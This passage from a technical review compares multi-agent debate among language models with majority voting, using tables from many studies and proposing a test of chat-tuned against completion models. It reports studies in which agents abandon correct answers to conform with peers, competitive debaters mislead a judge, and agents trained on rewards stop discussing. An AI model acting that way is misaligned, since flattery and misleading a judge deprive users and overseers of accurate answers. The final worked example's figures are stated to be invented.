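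In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the set-up of Choi and colleagues with the same two models and a somewhat different set of tests. The vote beat a five-round debate in 11 of 16 comparisons. Debate beat the vote for both models on formal logic and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. More generally, Zhu and colleagues found that debate tends to help more on harder tests. This doesn't show that the agents were weighing arguments, because the counting model also predicts a small gain on questions that agents usually get wrong.

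They also found that debate helped more when the first answers were more varied. The correlation is statistically significant but weak (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama), and it explains at most half a percent of the variation in how much debate helped.

### Right answers lost and wrong answers repaired

Average accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change, because changes from right to wrong offset changes from wrong to right. The data from Hao and colleagues let us track both kinds of change. The first three rows of the table count individual agents' answers, and the last two count the group's majority answers.

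| Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reconsiders alone | 727 | 452 | +275 |
| Agent holds firm alone, then adopts a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 349 | 295 | +54 |
| Agent holds firm both times, then adopts a peer's answer on seeing the reasoning | 146 | 166 | −20 |
| Group: from the first vote to a vote after reconsidering alone | 130 | 75 | +55 |
| Group: from that vote to a vote after full debate | 107 | 107 | 0 |

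The first vote was right on 3,735 of the 4,900 questions, or 76.22%. Reconsidering alone repaired 130 group answers and lost 75:

3,735 + 130 − 75 = 3,790 right, or 77.35%

The vote after full debate was right on 77.35% of questions, 1.1 points more than the first vote. The agents gained just as much by reconsidering their answers alone, so a tester who compared only the first and last votes would wrongly credit the gain to discussion. The 95% confidence interval for what discussion added beyond reconsidering alone runs from −0.6 to +0.6 points, and the debate used 57% more tokens.

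A changed answer may not be due to peer pressure, since agents also change their answers when they reconsider alone. GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers on these questions this way. Of the answers that changed after agents saw their peers' answers, 55% had also changed without them. The rate ranges from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) found fewer changes in stronger models.

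Discussion corrected at least as many wrong answers as it spoiled right ones in all eight combinations of model and test that Hao and colleagues examined, but the difference was statistically clear only for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. Other studies have found the opposite. In *SLMJury* (2026), which used small models to judge answers, debate between three copies of Qwen3-4B lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 87.0%. When the copies disagreed at the start, the wrong ones persuaded the correct one to change its answer in 35–40% of cases.

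Following the majority is often sensible. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. But in *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026), when three different models disagreed, the minority was right in about one case in four, and an agent that always joins the majority would be wrong in those cases.

Telling agents to care about being right doesn't seem to stop them from abandoning right answers during discussion. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) promised agents a payoff for each correct answer, but the agents still did this about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

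### Three ways a debate can fail

Bertalanič and Fortuna found that their ten-agent debates did worse than private revision, and they describe three ways debate fails. In sycophantic conformity, agents adopt the most popular answer regardless of its merits. In contextual fragility, reading other solutions leads agents to abandon a correct line of reasoning. In consensus collapse, at least one agent has the right answer but the vote selects a wrong one.

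Conformity was highest for Qwen2.5-7B on the MMLU questions, where agents adopted the previous round's most popular answer 85.5% of the time. A few peers were enough to produce high conformity. On GSM-Hard, the rate was 69.4% when each agent saw two others and 73.4% when it saw nine. These rates include cases in which the popular answer was right, so they don't measure how much harm conformity does.

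Fragility was highest for Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, where its agents abandoned a right answer 70.0% of the time. That figure may partly reflect the 350-token limit on replies. On MMLU, where Ministral had 1,024 tokens, its agents abandoned right answers only 14.8% of the time.

The rates of loss and repair can't be compared directly, because they apply to different numbers of agents. If a share a of the agents is right, then

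change in accuracy = (1 − a) × repair rate − a × loss rate

This is zero when a equals the repair rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Above that break-even accuracy, another round lowers accuracy. The table gives the rates that Bertalanič and Fortuna measured, the resulting break-even accuracy and the agents' average accuracy at the end of the debate.

| Test and model | Loss rate | Repair rate | Break-even | Final agent accuracy |
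|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73% | 56.1% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 70.0% | 10.7% | 13% | 14.4% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 10.9% | 8.0% | 42% | 36.9% |
| MMLU, Qwen | 12.9% | 18.9% | 59% | 59.9% |
| MMLU, Ministral | 14.8% | 17.7% | 54% | 59.0% |
| MMLU, Llama | 21.4% | 15.8% | 42% | 43.8% |

Discussion gains nothing for Qwen on MMLU. About 60 of every 100 agents start with the right answer. Roughly eight of those lose it, and eight of the other 40 find it. Bertalanič and Fortuna call the exchange constructive because the repair rate is higher than the loss rate, but the repair rate applies to fewer agents. Qwen on GSM-Hard is the only case with a clear gap between the agents' accuracy and the break-even point, so another round would be most likely to help there.

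Bertalanič and Fortuna measure consensus collapse by the share of questions on which some agent has the right answer but the vote is wrong. After debate, this gap was 32.3% for Ministral on GSM-Hard, again with the short replies, and 5.7% for Qwen. They attribute the gap to conformity, but Qwen's was larger, at 9.3%, after private revision. With ten agents, one will often be right by luck, so the gap isn't a good measure of the harm that discussion does.

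A comparison of individual agents with the group's vote gives a clearer picture. In three of the six combinations, debating agents were individually more accurate than agents that revised alone, yet their vote was less accurate:

| Test and model | Agents after debate | Vote after debate | Agents after private revision | Vote after private revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 56.1% | 58.8% | 54.0% | 61.0% |
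| GSM-Hard, Llama | 36.9% | 39.3% | 32.2% | 41.0% |
| MMLU, Llama | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.4% | 47.7% |

Voting added between one and three points after debate, and between five and nine after private revision. Agents that have talked tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote corrects fewer of them, as in the calculation with counting agents. Hao and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-4o. On the questions where agents had disagreed, individual accuracy was 45.9% after full debate and 42.2% after reconsidering alone, but the group's vote didn't improve. Measuring only the average agent's accuracy would suggest that discussion works, which is true for a system that uses one agent's final answer without a vote.

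## Which changes to the basic procedure have helped

Anyone designing a debate makes about a dozen choices, of which the number of agents and the number of rounds are only two. Motger and colleagues sort these choices into three groups: who takes part, how the agents exchange messages, and how the debate ends. The 141 studies in their survey contain 151 distinct designs. For most choices, one option is far more common than the rest:

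| Choice | Most common option | Share | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Copies of one model | 81.5% | Different models in one debate |
| Who reads whom | Everyone reads everyone | 72.2% | Rings, chains, separate groups |
| Changes to those links during a debate | None | 88.7% | Dropping agents that don't help |
| Content of messages | Full replies | 86.1% | Summaries, filtered replies |
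| Memory | The current debate only | 94.7% | Past debates, retrieved documents |
| Final answer | Majority vote | 46.4% | Unanimous agreement, a judge's assessment |

The last row covers only the 97 designs that specify how to reach a final answer.

Motger and colleagues conclude that researchers settled on this pattern by convention and rarely compared it with the alternatives. At least 42% of the designs follow the whole pattern, because those that depart from the common option on links, changes to links, messages or memory add up to at most 58%. The exact figure can't be worked out from the separate shares.

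The survey describes designs but does not measure which of them work. A change to the procedure should beat both ordinary debate and a vote that uses the same models and about as much computation. Few changes have been compared with such a vote.

### Mixed teams

Copies of one model share its misconceptions, so an obvious change is to bring in a different model. Zhang and colleagues did this by choosing between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B at random, with equal probability, each time an agent had to reply. An agent could therefore change models between rounds, and with three agents there was a one-in-four chance that all the first answers came from the same model.

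They added this step to four debate methods. The scores are averages over nine tests:

| Debate method | Average of the two uniform teams | Better uniform team | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 72.1% | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 70.0% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 72.2% | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 72.1% | 75.7% | 74.0% |

All four mixed teams beat the average of the uniform teams, but AgentVerse's mixed team did worse than its better uniform team, and ChatEval's was only slightly ahead.

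Zhang and colleagues also compare the best mixed team's 76.7% with 72.5%, the average score of the two models when each answers alone with a chain of thought. They call this a 5.8% improvement, which is a relative figure for a difference of 4.2 points. But one could simply use the better model alone. Averaging each model's published scores gives 77.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 68.0% for Llama, so a single reply from GPT-4o-mini was about as accurate as the mixed debate, which took around six calls.

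That comparison is a little unfair to the mixed team, because its prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. With that request added, its average rose to 79.3%. Self-consistency has no score on the two programming tests, where correct programs can differ and there is no single answer to vote on. On the other seven tests, the averages are:

| Method, with step-by-step reasoning | Average |
|---|---|
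| GPT-4o-mini, self-consistency | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, uniform debate | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama, mixed debate | 82.1% |

The first two rows are consistent with Ferreira and colleagues' finding that debate and sampling tied with smaller models. The mixed team's 1.7-point lead is the best evidence for mixed teams in this study. The lead comes mostly from tests of knowledge and exam skills, such as MMLU, where the mixed team scored 87.3% and self-consistency scored 82.1%. On MATH, the mixed team scored slightly lower than the uniform debate.

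That comparison doesn't include a vote over answers from both models. Ferreira and colleagues ran this control for 80 teams of three models from different families or generations. Every team debated for three rounds, and the control took a majority vote among nine independent answers, three from each model. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, an unrounded difference of 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). Debate won 83 of the 320 comparisons, and on a second set of questions it scored 0.93 points below the vote.

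Other line-ups gave similar results. Debate scored 2.7 points below the vote when two of the three agents ran on the stronger of two models. The two methods roughly tied when five agents shared four models, although debate scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU in one version of that line-up.

A mix of different small models can clearly still do better than one model. In 19 combinations of team and knowledge test, a debate among weak or middling models beat the team's best member by at least 10 points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for the vote, even though Ferreira and colleagues chose the cases because debate did well in them. The models therefore don't need to talk to each other to get this benefit.

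The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues show that a mixed debate beats the average of its members, as most votes also do. Ferreira and colleagues show that such a debate doesn't usually beat a vote over the same members. It is still unclear whether the mixed team of GPT-4o-mini and Llama gained its extra 1.7 points from discussion or just from access to a second model.

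A fairly small experiment could settle this. A tester could draw three chain-of-thought answers from each of those two models, take a vote, and compare the result with a six-call mixed debate on the same questions. The tester would have to choose a tie-breaking rule in advance, because the vote splits three to three whenever each model gives the same answer all three times but the two models disagree. Discussion might have an advantage on those questions, since the better argument could break the tie. The test would also be worth repeating with stronger models, because most of the models Ferreira and colleagues mixed were small.

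### Roles and personas

An easier way to vary a team is to give agents running the same model different roles. About half of the designs in the survey do this.

Multi-Persona, the method with a "devil" and a judge, comes from Liang and colleagues (2023). Zhang and colleagues tested a version in which the program tells the devil that it disagrees with the first agent, the "angel", and asks the devil for its own answer and reasons. The judge can ask for further rounds, up to a limit of five.

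In Multi-Persona, the devil has to object even when the angel is right. GPT-4o-mini answers most of these questions correctly, so the devil usually argues for a wrong answer. Multi-Persona averaged 67.5% on the nine tests, compared with 71.4% for a direct answer and 77.0% for a chain of thought. On MATH it scored 51.9%, about 20 points below a direct answer. Smit and colleagues found that letting the devil agree more often can help.

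Chan and colleagues built ChatEval to judge the quality of texts. In its three versions, the agents speak in turn and read everything said so far, all reply at once, or all reply at once and have an extra agent summarise each round. At the end, the program takes a vote if the verdicts are categories and an average if they are numbers.

Zhang and colleagues used the version of ChatEval in which agents speak in turn, with agents called General Public, Critic and Scientist. The prompt for General Public describes someone who is interested in "the story" and wants updates on "the investigation", which may suit a news article but is irrelevant to a physics exam question. When the prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, ChatEval averaged 77.2% and the procedure of Du and colleagues, which has no personas, averaged 78.2%. The two methods also differ in who speaks when, so this comparison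 doesn't isolate the effect of personas. An early speaker can influence everyone who follows, and Motger and colleagues note that researchers seldom control for speaking order.

Ferreira and colleagues ran a much better test, in which they kept the debate the same and varied only the personas. They wrote 50 unusual ones, including a Zen master who communicates in koans. To measure how different two personas were, they gave the model a sentence describing each one and compared the resulting internal vectors. If the cosine similarity of two vectors is s, the diversity of the pair is

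det = 1 − s²

so a pair with similarity 0.9 scores 0.19 and a pair with similarity 0.5 scores 0.75. For three personas, the score is the determinant of the 3 × 3 table of similarities. It is zero if two of the personas are identical and 1 if all three vectors are at right angles.

Fifty personas make 19,600 possible teams of three. For each of the 23 models, Ferreira and colleagues scored all of them and chose 11 teams, from the most alike to the most different. The table compares the two extremes with a debate that had no personas, in percentage points:

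| Test | Most alike | Most different |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| MMLU | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 | −4.4 |

Personas lowered accuracy even when all three agents had nearly the same one, so clashing styles can't be the main problem. Teams with more varied personas recovered some of the loss, but on average they were still less accurate than agents with no persona.

Personas also failed to give agents a wider range of answers to discuss, which is what designers mostly want from them. The personas changed how the agents wrote, but agents in the most varied teams disagreed in their first answers about as often as agents in the least varied ones.

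The personas were deliberately odd and the models mostly small, so the result may not apply to a role that suits the task, such as a pharmacist for a question about drug doses. The loss was also smaller for stronger models. But anyone who adds roles to a debate should also test it without them, since there is little evidence for the usual assumption that roles help.

### Fewer readers and richer messages

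Most designs let every agent read every other agent, which is expensive. If each agent instead reads k others, along with its own earlier replies, the total for replies of L tokens is

tokens of replies read = L × n × (k + 1) × r(r − 1) / 2

In a fully connected debate, five agents read 75 replies over three rounds, because each agent reads all five replies, including its own, in every round. Arranging the agents in a ring, so that each reads only its own reply and those of its two neighbours, cuts the total to 45.

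Motger and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which such sparse connections maintained or raised accuracy. Debate then takes less computation, but it isn't necessarily better than a vote. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, Llama's best debate used sparse connections and still did worse than the vote.

Agents can also exchange something richer than text. In CIPHER, a method by Pham and colleagues, an agent passes on an average of the vectors that represent the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one token at each step. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the next agent receives a blend of all three, which gives it some information about the first agent's uncertainty. According to Motger and colleagues, this was the only design in the survey that didn't use ordinary language, and it gained between 0.5% and 5% over debate in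 text.

That result compares the method with debate, not with a larger vote. The method also needs access to the models' internals, which most commercial services don't provide, and it works only between models that represent tokens the same way, which excludes many teams of different models.

### A more varied start and stated confidence

A debate is unlikely to reach the right answer if no agent starts with it. Zhu and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers and started the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible.

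The method's weakness is that it discards information about how common each answer was. Suppose six of the ten answers are right and the other four are wrong in four different ways. A vote among the ten would get the question right. The selected five would contain one copy of each answer, so the right answer's share would fall from six in ten to one in five. Zhu and colleagues prove that a varied start helps, but their proof assumes that a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of different answers rises, which may not hold in cases like this one.

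Their second change was to have each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10. Models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained them with a reward based on

z × log(w) + (1 − z) × log(1 − w)

where w is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that is right 60% of the time earns −0.67 on average if it reports 0.6, and −0.98 if it reports 0.9, so exaggerating doesn't pay. A second stage of training rewarded agents for getting the answer right after they had read the others' answers and confidence.

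In the counting model of debate, discussion leaves the average agent no more accurate than before. Giving more weight to confident answers could change that. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, this weighting raises the agents' belief in the right answer on average.

The table shows average scores over eight test sets, with five agents and five rounds. The eight include MMLU as a whole and, separately, two of its subjects.

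| Method | Answers generated | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among first answers | 5 | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary debate | 25 | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Varied start | 30 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Trained confidence | 25 | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Both changes | 30 | 75.1% | 70.6% |

Both changes raised debate's score from below the vote's to above it. The gains also appeared on two tests that Zhu and colleagues kept out of training. On one of them, GPQA, the combined method scored 35.2% with Llama, compared with 29.0% for the vote.

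However, the vote used only five answers from the original model, while the debates generated 25 or 30 and used the trained one. A version trained to combine answers without confidence scores, and given the same varied start, averaged 73.1% for Qwen and 69.3% for Llama. Adding confidence scores raised those averages by about two points for Qwen and a little over one for Llama.

The most useful missing comparison is a vote among 30 answers from the trained model, with each answer weighted by the confidence stated with it. If that vote did as well as the debate, the benefit would come from better confidence estimates, and the debate would be unnecessary.

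When Zhu and colleagues trained agents with rewards for accuracy and confidence, the agents stopped responding to each other and wrote only their final answers. Apparently they could earn these rewards without much discussion. Zhu and colleagues had to add a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think" to get them talking again.

Another of their results is hard to explain. For Qwen, the varied start raised the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five from 79.2% to 91.0%, but the average number of different answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. If both figures are right, roughly three-quarters of the extra answers must have been correct, which is a high share for answers that an ordinary draw of five had missed.

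Raising the temperature, a simpler way to seek variety, didn't work. Going from 1.0 to 1.2 barely changed the number of different answers and made replies worse. Qwen often gave the same answer in another language, such as Korean. Ferreira and colleagues likewise found that spreading temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0 changed the accuracy of a vote by less than half a point.

### Learning from earlier debates

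Confidence can also come from an agent's record. Jin and colleagues give each agent a memory of past debates on questions whose answers are known. Before each revision, the program retrieves a few cases that resemble the current debate and adds them to the agent's prompt.

Which cases it retrieves depends on how much the agents agree. Relevance to the current debate, counted only for cases that ended well, gets a weight of

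1 − 0.9 × (share of agents that agree)

and the rest of the weight goes to being different from the cases already chosen. When all three agents agree, relevance has a weight of only 0.1, so the selection is more likely to include debates that went wrong. When two of them agree, its weight is 0.4.

The program also uses the same cases to calculate a confidence score for each of the other agents. The score is based on how often that agent was right in those cases, with more weight given to cases in which it replied in a similar way. The program labels the agent's current reply "high confidence" if the score is above 0.55 and "low confidence" if it is below 0.45.

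Jin and colleagues compared this with a vote among nine answers, which matches the nine calls of a full debate. Averages are over four tests:

| Model | Self-consistency | Ordinary debate | With memory and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.6% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 77.1% | 78.0% |

The four tests have 753 questions in total, which gives each average a standard error of nearly two points. The leads over self-consistency for the first two models, 1.4 and 2.9 points, could therefore be noise. Qwen3-8B's lead of 7.4 points is much too large to be noise, but ordinary debate already accounts for 6.5 of those points. Removing the memory raised the score slightly, to 78.2%.

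Self-consistency with Qwen3-8B scored low on the hardest MATH-500 problems, which suggests that a token limit may also have held it back. Jin and colleagues allowed 6,144 tokens per reply, and Qwen3 can use several times that many on a hard problem if its thinking mode is on.

The method can also look up hundreds of solved questions from the same test, which the vote can't. To check whether that explains the gain, Jin and colleagues gave a single agent the same memory. Across two models and two tests, it averaged 62.0%, compared with 59.9% without the memory and 66.3% for the full method. A single agent with the memory therefore didn't match the full method, but they didn't try a vote among nine such agents, which would be the fair comparison.

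The largest reported gains were on questions where most agents started out wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B on economics, the new method got 29.4% of these right, against 17.6% for ordinary debate. But the questions were selected because most agents in the ordinary debate had started out wrong. If the new method generated its own first answers, some of those would have been better by luck, and it would have scored higher even if the discussion was no better.

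### Competing, agreeing or informing a judge

A judge makes the final decision in 39% of the surveyed designs, so the debaters' instructions affect what the judge reads. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that both usual instructions are flawed. Telling debaters to win encourages them to mislead the judge, and telling them to agree encourages them to drop objections the judge ought to hear.

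The test task was error detection, in which two models each read a response written by another model, such as a maths problem written to meet certain requirements, and decide whether it contains a mistake. Different models miss different mistakes, so a judge that could always tell which of the two was right would make between 18% and 77% fewer errors than the better model alone, depending on the pair and the task.

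Real debates fell far short of that. Debaters that were told to win misread the requirements and called sound work "fundamentally flawed". In four of the six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the stronger model on its own. Debaters that sought agreement repeated each other's arguments almost word for word, and strong models often gave up correct judgements to agree with weaker models.

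Chen and colleagues propose a collaborative debate in which each debater looks for evidence the other has missed, accepts correct points, and lists ways its own claims could be wrong, rather than trying to win. Debaters must also quote the text they rely on, and the system checks that each quotation matches the original exactly. Of the three kinds of debate, only this one beat the stronger single model on average. Chen and colleagues report that it also beat self-consistency and voting with the same number of tokens.

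Their theory uses an idea from economics to explain why competition failed. The debaters can say anything without penalty, so one stable outcome is that both make arguments unrelated to the truth and the judge learns to ignore them. Competitive instructions alone therefore can't guarantee that a debate will help.

The theory ranks collaboration first, agreement second and competition last. But that ranking depends a lot on the definitions, because Chen and colleagues assess competitive debate by its worst stable outcome and the other two by their best. They acknowledge that other researchers have found competitive debates that do inform a judge, so the theory doesn't show that competition is always worse.

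The choice of score also matters. They use F2, which combines precision (the share of reported errors that are real) with recall (the share of real errors that are reported):

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

F2 gives more weight to recall than to precision, because a missed error is often worse than a false alarm. But if half the responses contain errors, a judge that reports an error every time has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F2 of 0.83. A debate could therefore raise F2 just by making the judge report errors more often, so it's important to look at precision as well.

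The check on quotations may explain part of the gain, since it gives the judge reliable information that ordinary debaters don't provide. A single model could use the same check on its own claims. Collaborative debate is still one of the more promising changes, because it addresses a failure that shows up clearly in the transcripts. Testing collaborative debate without the check, and a single agent with it, would show how much the collaboration itself contributes.

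### Debating only some questions

Most questions don't need a debate. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the agents disagreed on only about a fifth of the questions, so debating only those would avoid most of the debates. Shared mistakes would go unchallenged, but agents that all start with the same wrong answer rarely correct it by debating anyway. Jin and colleagues use a similar rule and end a debate as soon as all the agents agree.

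More elaborate methods try to predict whether a debate will help. In iMAD, from November 2025, a single agent answers the question and then criticises its own answer. A small classifier checks the wording for signs of hesitation and starts a debate only if it predicts that the debate will correct a mistake. The method of Yoa and colleagues relies on the agents' confidence.

In debates run by Ferreira and colleagues, 7.6% of agents' answers went from wrong to right and 4.0% went from right to wrong, a net gain of 3.6 points for the average agent. A perfect rule would keep all the corrections and avoid all the losses, roughly doubling that gain. Any real rule would do worse, and a vote already recovers some of the lost answers.

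The same figures may explain why such a rule is hard to find. Debate did no harm to 96% of the answers, so it's easy to identify questions on which it is safe, but every agent already gets many of those right, which makes debating them pointless. A useful rule has to find the 7.6%, and hesitation is an ambiguous clue because an agent may hesitate when its answer is wrong and another agent can correct it, or when the question is too hard for all of them.

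Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi could predict where a debate would leave the answer no worse, but not where it would improve it.

A rule for choosing which questions to debate also needs the right baseline. Comparing it with debating every question mostly shows that skipping pointless debates saves computation. Voting can save computation in the same way, by drawing more answers only while the result is still in doubt, and Ferreira and colleagues cite several such methods that use fewer samples without losing accuracy. The fair comparison is between debating the questions that the rule selects and using the same computation to draw extra independent answers to them.

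## Testing whether debate helps chat-tuned and completion models equally

Suppose debate adds six points to a chat-tuned model's score and two points to the score of the completion model it was tuned from. This result alone is weak evidence that chat tuning makes a model better at debating.

The revision prompt could explain the gap between chat-tuned and completion models. It instructs the model to update its answer, and a completion model may not follow that instruction. If it doesn't, we can't tell from its low score whether it could have learned from a better solution.

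Differences in headroom also distort the comparison, as they did in Althoubi's voting results. A completion model usually starts lower, so it has more room to improve, while an unsuitable revision prompt limits its gains. A claim that one model benefits more is much stronger if it holds both in points and as a share of the errors each model had left.

### A design with twelve scores

The test uses a completion model and the chat-tuned model its developer made from it. Each model answers the same questions twice, once as plain text and once with the chat template, as in the four-way comparison by Shapira and colleagues. For each of the four combinations, the tester records the accuracy of a single answer, a debate, and a majority vote with the same budget as the debate. The single-answer score needs no extra calls, because it is the average accuracy of the answers in the vote.

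The main result is a difference between two gains:

(debate − vote) for the chat-tuned model − (debate − vote) for the completion model

The experiment should test each model with two revision prompts, one with only the instruction and one that adds solved examples of revising an answer. The prompt for the vote should include the same example problems with ordinary solutions. Otherwise the debating agents will have seen more solved problems than the voters.

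When every agent in a debate runs on the same model, the chat-tuned and completion models each read only arguments written by copies of themselves. If one model gains more from debate than the other, it may be better at writing arguments or better at using the ones it reads. Giving both models the same prepared solutions to read would isolate the effect of reading.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) used prepared messages in this way. Each model answered alone, then answered again after being told that several other models agreed on a different answer. Resistance is the rate at which a model keeps a right answer when the others are wrong, and receptivity is the rate at which it accepts a right answer after giving a wrong one. These rates depend less on headroom than a raw gain does, but they don't remove the problem entirely,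 because the weaker model's right answers will mostly be to easier questions. A tester can deal with that by measuring resistance only on questions both models got right alone, and receptivity only on questions both got wrong.

It would also help to have agents revise their answers without seeing other agents' work, as Bertalanič and Fortuna did. If the completion model's answers still become unreadable, the problem is the revision step and not the other agents' arguments.

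### A worked example with invented numbers

All the scores in this table are made up.

| Model and format | Single answer | Vote | Debate, instruction only | Debate, with revision examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-tuned, chat template | 72% | 78% | 81% | 81% |
| Chat-tuned, plain text | 66% | 73% | 75% | 76% |
| Completion, plain text | 62% | 70% | 66% | 73% |
| Completion, chat template | 45% | 54% | 47% | 56% |

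With each model in its native format and only an instruction to revise, the difference between the gains is

(81 − 78) − (66 − 70) = 3 + 4 = 7 points

A paper that stopped there could report that debate helps chat-tuned models and harms completion models. With the revision examples, the difference becomes

(81 − 78) − (73 − 70) = 0 points

The completion model could already use other agents' solutions, but it needed to be shown what a revision looks like. The difference also shrinks in the other formats: from 6 points to 0 when both models get plain text, and from 10 to 1 when both get the chat template.

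When each model uses its native format, debate improves both scores by 3 points, but it removes 14% of the chat-tuned model's errors (3 of 22 points) and 10% of the completion model's (3 of 30). With differences this small, it would be sensible to conclude that the test found no clear advantage for either model.

### How many questions a 3-point difference needs

Miller's paired method gives each question a score of +1, −1 or 0. If only one of debate and the vote is right on a share c of the questions, the variance of a model's score is about c. Subtracting one model's score from the other's gives a variance of about 2c, assuming that the two scores are unrelated. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs

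N = 2c × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

questions. If c is 10% for both models and d is 3 points, then

N = 0.20 × 7.84 / 0.0009 ≈ 1,740

This assumes one run per method and questions that are independent of each other. It is also twice the number needed to detect a 3-point gain in a single model. The answer depends heavily on c:

| Share of questions on which debate and vote differ | Questions needed |
|---|---|
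| 4% | 700 |
| 10% | 1,740 |
| 25% | 4,360 |

Published figures suggest the whole range is realistic. In the GPT-4o experiment by Hao and colleagues, debate and private revision differed on 4.4% of questions. Both started from the same first answers, so they differed less than separate runs would. At the high end, *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025) had two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B debate 2,400 mathematics problems. Answers changed from right to wrong 248 times and from wrong to right 348 times, a total equal to about 25% of the number of problems. These figures are only a rough guide to c, because they count changes during a debate and may count some problems more than once.

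A pilot run of a few hundred questions would give a better estimate. The study will need fewer questions if debate tends to help both models on the same questions, or if the tester averages over several runs. With only about 890 questions, a 3-point difference would equal two standard errors, but the study would miss a real difference of that size about half the time.

With 1,740 questions, a measured difference of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 points. GSM8K's test set has too few questions for this, but MMLU has plenty. If debate and the vote each take nine calls, the four combinations require about 125,000 calls, not counting the second revision prompt. That is feasible with small open-weight models, which are also the most likely to come in both chat and completion versions.

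### CIPHER's completion models

Published debates between completion models are rare, and no study appears to have run the full design. Pham and colleagues came closest in 2023 with CIPHER, a method in which agents exchange weighted averages of token vectors instead of text. They tested it on three completion models (LLaMA-65B, LLaMA2-70B and MPT-30B) and three models with further training (LLaMA2-Chat-70B, Falcon-40B-Instruct and WizardMath-70B).

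On GSM8K, all the models except WizardMath got the same plain-text prompts with solved examples, so LLaMA2-Chat-70B apparently debated without its chat template. WizardMath got the instruction format its developers recommend, with no examples.

The GSM8K revision prompt is a good template for anyone running completion models because its three examples show different responses. In one, the agent keeps its own correct answer. In another, it adopts the other agent's correct answer. In the third, both agents are wrong, and the agent finds the correct answer when revising. The examples for other tests are less reliable. In one for formal logic, the agent argues that a set of statements is inconsistent, then chooses an option that says it is consistent.

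The comparison with a vote covers only two completion models, with five replies for each method.

| Test | LLaMA2-70B, vote | LLaMA2-70B, text debate | LLaMA2-70B, CIPHER | LLaMA-65B, vote | LLaMA-65B, text debate | LLaMA-65B, CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.3% | 64.8% | 66.0% | 52.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% |
| High-school mathematics | 41.3% | 39.4% | 41.5% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
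| Psychology | 74.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 70.5% | 70.0% | 70.9% |
| Formal logic | 44.4% | 49.2% | 52.4% | 46.8% | 46.0% | 50.8% |
| Arithmetic | 79.7% | 81.1% | 85.0% | 29.8% | 30.4% | 33.0% |

On average, text debate scored 1.0 point above the vote for LLaMA2-70B and 0.3 points below it for LLaMA-65B. Both results are close to the tie that later studies found for chat-tuned models. CIPHER scored 3.2 points above the vote for LLaMA2-70B and 1.9 points above it for LLaMA-65B.

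CIPHER's lead is less certain than it looks. The method is deterministic, so its results don't vary between runs, but GSM8K, psychology and arithmetic had only 200 test questions each, so most of those scores have a standard error of about 3 points. The largest lead over the vote, 8 points on formal logic, is ten questions. Pham and colleagues also tuned the temperatures for each method, and they describe separate tuning questions only for the three larger tests. If they tuned on the test questions for the other two, those scores are probably too high, and CIPHER may have benefited more because it had two temperatures to adjust and the vote had one.

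For the chat-tuned models, Pham and colleagues report results only on GSM8K, and only for a single answer, text debate and CIPHER. Text debate beat a single answer, and CIPHER scored 0.5 to 3.5 points higher than text debate across the six models. LLaMA2-70B and LLaMA2-Chat-70B are the kind of pair this design needs, but the paper reports no voting result for the chat-tuned model, so we can't compare how much discussion added for each.

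### A completion model against its chat-tuned version

Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration*, had LLaMA-13B, a completion model, debate Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on 70,000 shared chatbot conversations. The two models answered seven sets of commonsense questions separately, then took turns arguing about the questions they disagreed on.

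LLaMA alone averaged 68.6%, Vicuna alone averaged 66.9%, and debate between them averaged 71.8%. Choosing the better model for each test would have given 70.6%, 1.2 points below debate. The comparison did not include a vote with a matched budget.

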